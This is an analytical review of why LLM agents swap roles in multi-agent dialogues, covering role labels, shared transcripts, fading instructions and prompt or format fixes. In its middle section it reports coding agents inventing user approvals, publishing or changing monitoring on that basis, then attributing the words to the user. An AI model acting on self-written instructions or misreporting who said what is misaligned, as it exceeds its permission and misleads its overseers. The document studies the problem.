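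Naous and colleagues found a larger gap on coding and maths tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the user was a model trained on real users' messages. That comparison has no human baseline, and the trained model often added demands that were not part of the task. Zhou and colleagues tested four models built for user simulation or human-like behaviour, including this trained model, and all four gave lower scores than people did. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complex instructions. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the trained model simulating users poorly rather than from GPT-4o being too helpful as a user.

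How much simulation inflates success rates also depends on which people and tasks researchers choose. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 retail tasks so that GPT-4o's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the simulated average 50%. With people in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%. It averaged 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average, but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, about 11 points below it.

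Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, which they defined as those it failed in all five runs with simulated customers. With people, the agent succeeded on these tasks 30.8% of the time. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task would fail all five runs 44% of the time. But chance is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

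Simulated customers can lower scores in other ways. *CUEing User Simulators* describes one that approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a turn to make the change.

Over-cooperative simulators could affect assistants' behavior as well as their test scores, because developers also train assistants on conversations with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that this training usually relies on models to play the user, although these are poor substitutes for people. An assistant trained with simulated users who volunteer every detail gets little practice in asking for the information it needs.

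### Cases that don't fit

Assistant training alone can't explain why some assistants reverse roles in most sales conversations and others in very few. Llama 3.1 models are post-trained assistants, yet they reversed roles in only about a tenth of sales conversations. The researchers who found the user role vector also found one in Llama 3.1 8B, and steering along it had similar effects. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has much the same opposition between user and assistant as Qwen, but it rarely turned from a buyer into a seller. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also kept their roles fairly well.

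It is also unclear whether models that are better assistants are worse at playing users. Naous and colleagues think they often are, partly because GPT-4o left the user's role three times as often as GPT-4o mini. But Zhou and colleagues found that within the GPT series, more capable models generally played customers more realistically.

Simulated patients are another difficulty for the argument. The doctor is the helper in a consultation, so a habit of helping should make patient agents act like doctors, but most did so rarely or never. A habit of answering may not explain these low rates either. Patients do spend most of a visit answering questions, but hotel customers also answer many questions, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed roles more often as a patient than as a buyer. If high rates are attributed to helping and low rates to answering, almost any result could fit the argument.

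The steering experiments also have limits. The user role vector comes from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the most effective layers differed between them. Llama and Granite (a small IBM model) sometimes produced repeated words and meaningless tokens at the steering strength that worked best in Qwen. The highest echoing rates came from Gemini models, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not analyse activations in the open Llama models either, so nobody has yet shown that an agent's activations move towards the assistant as it reverses roles.

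A model can also confuse roles without having been an assistant first. Naous and colleagues built their user model from a base version of Llama 3 and trained it only on the human side of conversations. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which a model of this kind, playing the customer, opened with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". BlenderBot mistook its identity in 2022, before today's assistant training was common. Trouble keeping track of which character is speaking could explain why a guest introduces itself as a thief, which a habit of helping can't easily explain.

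## How a model tells who said what

A model can use role labels and each message's position, style and content to keep track of which words are its own. The table shows how these cues apply to the hotel agent's question "Would you like to proceed with this booking?" as it appears in the customer agent's copy of the dialogue.

| Cue | The partner's message in an ordinary chat | The hotel's message in the customer agent's copy |
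|---|---|---|
| Role label | "User" | "User" |
| Position | Just before the model's reply | Just before the model's reply |
| Style | Often short and informal | Polite and complete |
| Content | Asks for help | Offers help |

In an ordinary chat, all four cues point to the same party. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on style or content, so training does little to teach it to rely on the label. In the customer agent's copy, the cues conflict. The label and position mark the question as the partner's, but its style and content resemble what the model itself usually writes.

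The label is also a small signal. It takes up a few tokens at the start of a message, and the text that follows is tokenized the same way whoever wrote it.

### Shortcuts that replace the label

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether models learn what role labels mean or only something that tends to accompany them. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples. In each one, a system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as input for that task or as a separate request. For example, the system message might ask whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user might write, "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the user's question.

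The training seemed to work. In tests where the user's message competed with the system's task, the share of correct responses rose from 10% to 90% on one set and from 4% to 33% on another.

The researchers then swapped the contents of the system and user messages but left the labels in place. A model that followed the labels would have done the other task, but the tested model's replies hardly changed. It had apparently learned to treat some kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appear.

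Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model also relied on position and treated the text nearest the beginning as its instructions. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task, correct responses in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm after the task. To check that distance mattered, not just the added words, they changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the text. Performance again got worse as these numbers placed the task further from the beginning.

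Extra training on the markers around the labels helped little, so they change the position numbers instead. They suspect the markers are a weak signal because the ordinary text models first learn from contains so few of them.

Training meant to teach models about roles can also make them less sensitive to labels. In another test, researchers used a system message to tell GPT-3.5 to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They added a sentence cancelling the restriction either to the system message, which has the authority to cancel it, or to the user's message, which doesn't. The table shows how often the model still refused.

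| | Sentence in the system message | Sentence in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 74% | 100% |
| After the training | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The original model's responses depended somewhat on who had cancelled the restriction, but the trained model refused almost every time regardless. A test that put the cancellation only in the user's message would have missed this.

These results come from fairly small or old models and concern system and user labels, whereas two agents in conversation mainly need to distinguish "user" from "assistant". If the same shortcuts apply there, a customer agent could mistake the other agent's offer of help for its own words, because offers of help usually come from the assistant. Measurements of model internals in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggest that a text's style can outweigh its label.

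### One transcript for two agents

Sometimes the labels themselves are wrong. *SPASM* proposes that this happens when two agents share a transcript, because each sentence has only one label, which can't be right for both its speaker and its hearer. For example, the client should read "I've been feeling a bit overwhelmed" as its own complaint, while the adviser should read it as something to respond to.

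The problem is clearest at the end of the text, where the model always continues as the assistant. The table uses a conversation about money from *SPASM*, on the assumption that the shared transcript labels the adviser "assistant", as in an ordinary chat.

| Message | Label in the shared transcript | Label in the client's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Client: "I've been feeling a bit overwhelmed with financial planning" | User | Assistant |
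| Adviser: "Maybe start with the basics" | Assistant | User |
| The client's next turn | Assistant | Assistant |

The client's next turn began, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", which is the adviser's role. Ten turns later, the client said "I'm here for you", and the adviser thanked it. The shared transcript labelled both the adviser's turns and the client's turns "assistant", so a model that followed the labels would make this mistake, treating the earlier advice as its own and adding more.

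*SPASM* compared a shared history with one in which each agent saw its own words as its own and the rest as its partner's. With separate views, people found no role reversals for any of nine pairings of models. With a shared history, they found role reversals in these shares of conversations:

| Model playing the client | GPT-4o mini as adviser | DeepSeek-V3.2 as adviser | Qwen-Plus as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
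| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

This is strong evidence that the way a program assembles the history can cause role reversal. But wrong labels affect some models more than others. Every client got the same kind of history, yet Qwen-Plus kept its role in most conversations and GPT-4o mini lost it in most. Perhaps Qwen-Plus made more use of the content, since its instructions described a person with money worries and the transcript showed which party had them.

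The comparison also doesn't establish why the shared history did so much harm. *SPASM* proposes three hypotheses, which are wrong labels, the habit of helping, and a feedback loop between the agents. Separate views could weaken all three, because they also remove the cues that can prompt a client to continue as a helpful assistant.

An experiment could test whether wrong labels or the habit of helping is the main cause of role reversal. Both agents would get a shared transcript in which the client has the "assistant" label, so the labels would be wrong for the adviser. The adviser should start describing money worries of its own if wrong labels are the main cause, while the client should still start giving advice if the habit of helping is.

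Wrong labels can't explain most of the role reversals in the hotel and car negotiations, because each agent had its own version of the history. GPT-4o still often reversed roles there as the customer, while the smaller GPT-4o mini never did as a client with its own version of the history in *SPASM*. The tasks may explain some of this difference, since *SPASM* told the adviser to talk like a casual peer and avoid lists and lectures, so the client saw less of the service language common in hotel bookings.

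### When the history doesn't alternate

In the shared transcript, the last message already has the "assistant" label when the client's turn comes, so the model has to write a second assistant message in a row. In December 2025, Østerbye designed and ran tests of how models handle histories that break the usual alternation. Language models wrote most of the text of the resulting paper, *The Turn-Taking Assumption*.

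The task took three messages: "aaa is 2", "bbb is 3" and a request for the sum. Østerbye gave it to 28 models from seven providers, seven times each, and changed only the labels and a few filler messages:

| History | Correct | Wrong | Error from the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three user messages, with "OK" from the assistant after the first two | 188 | 8 | 0 |
| Three user messages in a row | 177 | 10 | 9 |
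| Three assistant messages in a row | 0 | 196 | 0 |
| Three assistant messages, then "?" from the user | 182 | 7 | 7 |

When the dialogue contained only assistant messages, none of the 196 replies was correct. According to the paper, the models repeated the last message instead of doing the sum. Adding a question mark from the user raised the number of correct answers to 182.

The zero may partly be an artefact of the software. One model, Refuel LLM V2, returned an error in every run with three user messages in a row and in every run with the added question mark, but returned none with the all-assistant history. This is odd, because a service that rejects the first two irregular histories would probably reject the third too. The test program may have found no new reply and reported the last message in its own records, which would also explain why such different models all failed in the same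 way.

Even if the models did reply, repeating the message may not mean they were confused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a technique in which a developer ends the history with an unfinished assistant message and the model completes it. Anthropic no longer generally offers this for models from Opus 4.6 onwards, but the four Claude models in Østerbye's test were older. Such a model continues a final assistant message as the start of its own reply, and may have nothing to add if the message is already complete.

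The result with the question mark is more reliable and more informative about roles. All seven wrong answers came from Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model that failed with every history, and all seven errors came from Refuel. The other 26 models were right every time. According to the labels, the assistant had asked for the sum and the user had replied "?", perhaps out of puzzlement. A literal reading would have the assistant explain what it meant, but the models answered the question that the labels attributed to them.

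That was probably the most useful thing to do, since "?" can also mean "Well?" But it shows that the label on a question doesn't determine who answers it. A customer agent that reads the conversation this loosely could also lose track of who asked whether to go ahead with a booking.

### User messages that no user wrote

A model can also write its partner's next turn. OpenAI reported an early spoken case in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In testing, the voice version of GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it suddenly said "No!" and continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI added a program that compares the model's voice with the approved one and cuts off the output if they differ. This check works because the assistant has a fixed voice, but text has no equally clear sign of who is speaking.

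Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, described two written cases from January involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a user's computer. Dwyer asked it to preview an article and list the five worst errors. It found five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

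In the other case, Claude had searched for cheap flights and missed some routes. It asked whether to run the search again, then answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" It added that it would check the missing routes manually, which was apparently supposed to be Dwyer's job.

In the typo case, Claude reversed roles when it wrote the instruction to publish, and then misattributed that instruction when it said Dwyer had sent it. The misattribution probably did more damage, because an agent that recognised the instruction as its own would have had no permission to publish.

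Other users reported similar behavior. In April, Dwyer collected more examples in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Young and a colleague reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026) that while the agent was monitoring the training of other models, it wrote messages to itself between checks that began with "Human:". It then acted on them, sometimes by changing how it monitored the training. They saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

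In these messages, Claude took the role of the person being helped, even though it was already the assistant, the user was a person, and all four cues fitted the usual arrangement. A habit of helping doesn't explain this. The messages suggest that a model's ability to write both sides of a conversation can by itself lead it to take the wrong role, so a customer agent might sometimes take the hotel's role for the same reason.

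But the coding agents behaved differently from the customer agents. They invented a message from the user and then went back to working as the assistant. The customer agent in the Room 103 conversation sent a message in its own turn, but wrote what a hotel clerk would say.

### Was the model or the software at fault?

In April, Dwyer blamed the surrounding software, which assembles the model's history and runs its tools. In Dwyer's account, the software had put the "user" label on text that Claude had written for itself, so Claude read the history correctly when it said "that was your message". Alternatively, the text may have kept its "assistant" label and Claude attributed it to the user anyway.

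Dwyer then added an update that made the software explanation less certain, because readers had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The problem also seemed to occur when a conversation was close to the maximum length the model can read, although Dwyer's only evidence was readers' reports.

A comment under Young's post gives better evidence against the software explanation. The commenter pasted a late-March session in which Claude asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). After a notice that a background agent had finished, the words "Yes, please commit." appeared. The interface marked them with the bullet it used for Claude's messages, not the sign it used for the user's. So the software seems to have correctly attributed them to Claude, at least for display. When the user objected, Claude replied that the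 message "appeared as if it came from you" and said it had made no changes.

Another commenter suggested that Claude had garbled the markers that separate messages and continued as if writing the user's message. The software might not detect this, because it normally stops the model only at the marker that closes a message. If the model writes "Human:" as ordinary text instead of that marker, it can keep writing.

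In an engineering post, Anthropic acknowledged a software bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, so that Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing something. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April 2026 and says it caused the reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, but doesn't list invented user messages among the symptoms. An agent missing its earlier reasoning might guess that the user had asked for something, but the bug doesn't obviously explain why the agent would write the request in the user's voice.

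Reports continued after the fix. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page that tracks user complaints, lists one in which the model made up tool output "and even a user instruction". Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, seven weeks after it fixed the bug.

Anthropic also measures this kind of error in its models. For its system card, one model tested each Claude model in about 2,600 simulated sessions, and another scored the results. The tests mostly examined the models themselves, not products such as Claude Code. One score covers "situational hallucination", which means making up the contents of files, the output of tools or what the user said earlier. The score combines all three, so it gives no separate rate for made-up user messages.

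The "user" label becomes weaker evidence that a person wrote the text if software often uses it for automatic notices. According to LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to accept system messages partway through a conversation. Before that, a program sending Claude a notice in the middle of its work had to use another label, such as "user".

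The model probably contributed to at least some of these cases, and the software may have made them more likely. Settling a particular case would require the exact text the model received, including its labels, but most of the public evidence is screenshots and pasted sessions. Users also tend to post the most alarming cases, so the reports are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Filling in a missing answer

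In several of these cases, Claude wrote a reply or tool output that should have come from elsewhere but had not arrived. It asked about the flights and got no reply. It asked whether to commit the changes and next received a notice about a background agent. In the complaint about made-up tool output, some of the tool calls had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. A person would probably ask again, but a language model can write the answer itself, since an answer is a likely continuation of a text that contains a question. Only a handful of reports support this pattern, and the typo case fits it less well because Claude had not asked Dwyer anything.

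Two agents that take turns should run into this problem less often, because the program always delivers a reply before the next turn. But the reply may not contain an answer. When the hotel agent booked Room 103, it may have taken "Excellent!" as a yes or supplied the missing yes itself.

Researchers could study such cases more easily in agent pairs than in coding sessions, because the program that connects the agents records who sent each message. They could ask the hotel agent to quote the customer agent's agreement, then search the record for that quote.

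## Why errors grow with length and go uncorrected

Longer conversations contain more role reversals, for two possible reasons. The risk could rise with each turn, perhaps because the agent's instructions lose their effect. Or every turn could carry the same small risk, and longer conversations have more turns. If the risk per turn is constant, splitting a 20-turn negotiation into four short ones would prevent no reversals, and agents would not need reminders of their roles every few turns to make up for fading instructions.

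### When reversals begin

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that reversals began at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Conversations with a reversal averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for those without one.

The difference in length doesn't show that later turns are riskier. If a third of conversations contain a reversal and lengths have a standard deviation of about 2.5 turns, a constant risk per turn would produce a gap of 0.9 turns. A reversal can also make a conversation longer. For example, the customer agent that told the hotel agent "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" had already booked its room and could have stopped.

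The turn at which reversals begin is better evidence. If every turn in a conversation of $n$ turns is equally risky, the first reversal will on average come no later than the middle:

$$\text{average starting turn} \le \frac{n+1}{2}$$

For conversations that average 9.6 turns, the middle is turn 5.3. The observed average of 7.6 is well past that, so the risk probably rose as the conversations went on, assuming that both figures count turns in the same way.

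GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit this pattern. Their reversals began around turns 3 and 4 on average, while the averages for most models ranged from turn 6.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to turn 8.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Both models rarely reversed roles, so their averages come from few cases, some of which the judge may have mislabeled. If the early reversals are real, fading instructions are an unlikely cause, and the models may have misread their role from the start.

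The risk of reversal may also rise because of the stage of the negotiation rather than the length of the conversation. A confused customer agent is unlikely to say "You are all set" before there is a booking, and the hotel's messages probably sound most like customer service when a deal is close. An experiment could separate length from stage by adding five turns of small talk before the bargaining. If length matters, reversals should come earlier in the bargaining than they do without the small talk. If only the stage matters, they should come at the same point in the bargaining, five turns later in the conversation.

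### Fading instructions

One explanation for the rising risk involves attention, which a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Each earlier token gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt comes first, so its share may shrink as later messages add tokens.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in models that are now old. Two copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B talked for eight rounds, with one turn each per round. Each had its own instruction; for example, one had to reply in French and the other had to be very happy. To test the French speaker at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's latest message with a question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

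One study averaged the results of 200 conversations, with instructions drawn from a set of 100. The agents gradually stopped following their own instructions and increasingly followed their partner's, which they had never seen. This shows that an agent can pick up its partner's manner as its own instructions lose influence. It isn't role reversal, though, and some of it may be ordinary politeness, since people also tend to answer cheerful messages cheerfully.

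The researchers then measured how much attention went to the system prompt. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the text is $t$ tokens long, and the system prompt has $|s|$ tokens, its share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

This share stayed almost flat while the agent was writing and dropped sharply between its turns, when the partner's message arrived. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would be $|s|/t$ and would fall smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. Li, Liu and colleagues explain the observed pattern with a simplified geometric model, in which the agent's own words stay in the narrow region of the model's internal space where the system prompt lies, but the partner's words can widen that region. On this account, an agent's instructions fade because of what its partner adds, not just because the text gets longer.

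However, they acknowledge that this shows only that fading and falling attention occur together. Their attention plot also comes from a single part of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, in 12 conversations.

An intervention gives somewhat better evidence of a causal link. It raised the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi(t)$ to $\pi(t)^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 25% becomes 50%. The 70B model then followed its instructions better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. However, extra attention to the instructions could help even if something else had caused their influence to fade.

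A newer study, *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), had no second agent, so the models could not pick up a partner's role or instructions. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters and sent them scripted messages for more than 100 rounds. One script contained interview questions for the character, and the other contained practical requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers then made copies of each conversation that ended at ten different points and added test questions to the end of each copy.

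Under both scripts, the models drifted from their characters toward their default behavior. After 102 rounds of interview, a model playing the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant." The number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default assistant fell by 41%. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted somewhat.

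Agents lost their characters faster when the script consisted of practical requests, even in conversations of equal length. A hotel negotiation is also a practical task, so this result suggests that keeping a role is hard there too.

These findings fit well with the habit of helping, since fading could explain when an agent loses its role and the habit could explain which role it moves towards.

The timescales are very different, though. The test questions came about 11 rounds apart, and many of the negotiations finished in fewer than ten turns. A judge model also rated every reply, and its ratings declined over the whole conversation, but a decline spread over 100 rounds may be small by turn 8.

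### How one agent's slip affects the other

Each agent's output becomes part of the text that the other agent continues, so a slip by one can lead to a slip by the other. *SPASM* proposes this feedback loop as a cause of role reversal. Its conversation about money shows how the loop could work:

1. The client, which should be seeking help, suggests making a budget.
2. The adviser replies, "Totally, a budget can be really helpful."
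3. The history now contains an exchange in which the client gives advice and the adviser accepts it.
4. Language models tend to continue patterns in their text, so more advice from the client becomes likelier, as does more agreement from the adviser.

The loop can explain why a reversal lasts and spreads, but something else has to cause the first slip.

Conversations between people and chatbots show a similar pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of misunderstanding, such as users correcting the chatbot or rephrasing a request. In one collection of conversations, 12% of users' first turns contained such a sign, and when one did, the user's next turn had a 30% chance of containing one too. In another collection, the figures were 8% and 32%.

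A mixture of easy and hard conversations could produce the same numbers without one failure causing another. Suppose 18% of conversations are hard, with a 43% chance of trouble in each turn, and the rest have a 5% chance. The overall rate is then about 12%, and the rate after a troubled turn is about 30%, even though no turn affects the next. Some pairs of agents may likewise be prone to reversals throughout. To test whether one failure leads to another, researchers could insert the same scripted slip into half of a set of otherwise identical conversations and compare what follows.

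### How people repair misunderstandings

People can stop such a loop by pointing out that something has gone wrong. Conversation analysts use the term repair for the practices by which speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, distinguished between pointing out the trouble and fixing it, which different people may do. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair After Next Turn*, examined what happens when the trouble comes to light later. Together, these papers describe a series of opportunities:

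| When | Who acts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| In the same turn, or just after it | The speaker | "I'd like Room 103, sorry, 105." |
| In the next turn | The listener | "Room what?" |
| After a reply that shows a misunderstanding | The original speaker | "No, I meant the 5th of June." |
| After the speaker's next turn | The listener, who now sees the mistake | "Oh, you meant June!" |

Speakers get the first chance to correct their own mistakes, and they usually do. Even when listeners point out a problem, they often wait a moment first and then let the speaker fix it. For example, asking "Room what?" lets the guest name the right room.

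Speakers have later opportunities to repair a misunderstanding because each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before. If a guest asks for a room on the 5th and the clerk starts describing May rates, the guest learns that the clerk has the wrong month. If nobody notices then either, the conversation has no further regular opportunity for repair, and the misunderstanding can last.

Suppose a human clerk has offered Room 103 for $160, and the guest starts selling the room back. The clerk could put this right in two turns:

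| Speaker | Words | What the turn does |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | "I can let you have Room 103 for $160. Shall I book it for you?" | Makes the clerk's offer |
| Clerk | "Sorry, you're offering the room to me?" | Points out the trouble and leaves the guest to fix it |
| Guest | "Oh! No, I meant I'll take it." | Fixes the trouble and accepts the clerk's offer |
| Clerk | "Great. So that's one night for you, at $160?" | Checks the terms before booking |
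| Guest | "Yes, please." | Confirms |

### When the partner goes along with it

The hotel agent in the real Room 103 conversation confirmed the booking without doing any of this. The car dealer's agent said "Perfect! That sounds like a great deal" when its customer offered to include the backup camera, and the doctor agent thanked the patient agent that had spoken like a doctor. In all three printed extracts that continue after a reversal, the partner went along with it. But Shekkizhar and colleagues chose these extracts as illustrations and did not count how often partners corrected a reversal.

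A human clerk might also not have questioned the customer's odd phrasing. People often don't when they think they know what the other person wants, and this clerk stood to gain a $160 sale. But self-interest can't explain the car sale, in which the dealer's agent gave up $1,000.

The customer agents also had opportunities to correct themselves. A reasoning model can catch a mistake before it sends a message, but these models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role. The Room 103 customer had another chance when the hotel agent's confirmation showed that the hotel agent was still acting as the seller.

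A direct test of repair would give a seller agent a fixed conversation that ends with the customer's role reversal, then count how often the seller asks about the reversal, corrects it or goes along with it. Placing the same reversal at turn 3 and turn 9 would show whether corrections also become rarer as conversations get longer. The test should continue for several turns after any correction, because an agent may only seem to recover, as did most of the agents that had lost the Paul persona.

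### How seldom models ask

Researchers have more evidence on a related behaviour, asking what someone means. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 human conversations in which one person was a teacher, an emotional supporter or a fundraiser. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own reply.

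The model's replies were 77.5% less likely than human replies to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a simple acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their turns and the model in 0.6%. The model never asked for clarification as a supporter or fundraiser, though the human fundraisers rarely did either. In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" The model congratulated her and said it was a big responsibility.

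Post-training may be part of the reason. Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In one such dataset, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model on this data, its use of questions and acknowledgements matched that of humans less and less. A model with this training may learn to answer whatever it receives, even when a customer offers to sell it a hotel room.

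Instructions to ask more questions had mixed results. With such a prompt, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns as a supporter, up from 11% without it. Human supporters asked them in 28% of their turns. GPT-3.5's clarifying questions rose from none to about 1% of turns, but it didn't ask them at the points where human supporters had.

The 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. People playing the assistant in a separate dataset asked equally rarely, but their users corrected them in just 3% of turns, while chatbot users made corrections in 18%. Instead of asking, the chatbots often wrote more than the user wanted, which happened in 45% of their turns and 5% of the human assistants'. Chatbot users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, but comparing them with the chatbots is misleading by itself because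 users and assistants have different roles.

The researchers also built a test from 1,740 real requests, for which the right response was a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a plain answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only 2% of the time when one was. The test is strict. For example, only a clarifying question counts as correct in reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", though a general answer would also be useful. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

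Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% with help from a second model, which predicted from each request whether the user would run into trouble. Llama then received an instruction to ask the appropriate kind of question. So even a small model can ask a question when it is prompted to. In a hotel negotiation, the hotel agent or its software would first have to detect that the customer had started selling.

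## Prompts, message formats and turn control that keep roles in place

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions, the form of its replies, the conversation history it receives and the rules for when it takes a turn. The effects range from almost none to the elimination of all role reversals in one set of tests.

### Telling the agent which party it is

The easiest remedy is to forbid role reversal in the prompt, as Li and colleagues did in CAMEL in 2023. The assistant's prompt named both agents' occupations and continued, "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" Here "me" referred to the user agent, as if that agent had written the prompt. In the user agent's prompt, they repeated the ban and told the agent to always give instructions and not to ask questions.

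Li and colleagues still found role reversals in the resulting conversations. They didn't run the same tasks without the ban, so nobody knows how many reversals it prevented. Das and colleagues later found flips in 2.94% of the conversations.

Shekkizhar and colleagues did compare prompts. They wrote three descriptions of each agent's role and left the rest of its instructions unchanged. These are the versions for the hotel customer:

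| Prompt | What it tells the customer agent |
|---|---|
| Minimal | It is a customer agent |
| Behavioral | It should act as someone who needs a room and wants the best value |
| Identity boundary | It represents only the customer's interests and isn't responsible for the hotel's success, revenue or occupancy |

Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed roles in 64% to 73% of conversations across the three prompts. That nine-point gap may be due to chance. If the commercial conversations were split evenly among the prompts, the model had at most about 120 with each, and the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about seven points even if the prompts had no effect. OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce role reversal but not eliminate it.

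The prompts they tested could be improved, however. "Customer agent" is ambiguous because it could also mean someone who works in customer service. The behavioral prompt clears this up, but the identity boundary prompt tells the agent that it is booking a room "for yourself", while the instructions below say it is booking for a human. The boundary also covers whose interests the agent serves but not what it may say. An agent could serve only the customer's interests and still write, "I can hold the room for you until six." The results therefore show that a few sentences about loyalty don't fix the worst model, but not what would happen if the prompt told the customer agent never to offer rooms or confirm bookings.

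Some prompts specify what a model should do in each turn instead of who it is. *ISE* instructs the simulated user to confirm the agent's previous action and then make the single most useful next request in each turn after an opening overview. A model that follows these instructions has little opportunity to start doing the agent's work.

Examples can also show an agent where its role ends. In *Mind Your Own Role*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents in software development teams did work assigned to another role, as when a code reviewer rewrites the code. With ordinary role instructions, this happened in 42.67% of 1,200 tasks in ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Adding examples of agents keeping to their roles and of agents overstepping them lowered the rate to 25.92%. In MetaGPT, a similar system running on a different model, the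 rate fell from 25.33% to 18.75%.

These teams ran on small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and shared a goal, so the examples might help a negotiator more or less than they helped a code reviewer. But they would be easy to try. For example, a hotel customer's prompt could include a correct reply that accepts a room and an incorrect one that offers it.

### Making every reply state a role

The most effective remedy that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested requires the agent to fill in two fields, first "role", with a short description of its identity, and then "message", with its reply to the partner. For example, a customer agent might write "customer booking a room" and then "Yes, please book Room 12." The software passes only the message to the partner.

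A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a role field written before the message can influence the message. The model states its role just before it starts the message on every turn, however long the conversation gets. This also forces the agent to consider which party it is before it replies, which reasoning models rarely did on their own. More reasoning effort barely changed the rate of role reversal, so the content of what a model writes before it replies may matter more than the length.

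With this format, the rate was 9%. It would be misleading to compare this with the study's highest rate of about 70%, because that came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shekkizhar and colleagues left the Gemini models out of this test. Those models had trouble using tools and structured replies together. The test covered 24 pairings of GPT and Claude Sonnet models, whose earlier rates were much lower:

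| Model playing the customer | Average earlier rate across hotels, cars and supplies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Below 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 13% |
| GPT-4o | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | At least 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average rate was at least about 14%. Its highest and lowest rates across the three domains differed by about 43 points, so the average would reach that figure even if the two lower rates were zero.

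GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had little room to improve, so most of the benefit must have come from other models. If GPT-4o's rate fell to about 9%, the format, which adds one line to each reply, prevented nearly three-quarters of its reversals. With the same correction for the judge's errors as the earlier rates, the fall would be from about 32% to 12%, which is still a large improvement.

Nobody has shown that the format works for the models that need it most. A plain-text version might avoid the technical problem with Gemini. The agent would start each message with a line stating its role, and the software would remove the line before sending the message.

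The software could also compare the stated role with the assigned one and request a new reply if they differ. This would catch a customer agent that calls itself a hotel agent, but not one that calls itself a customer and then sells a room.

### Reminders partway through

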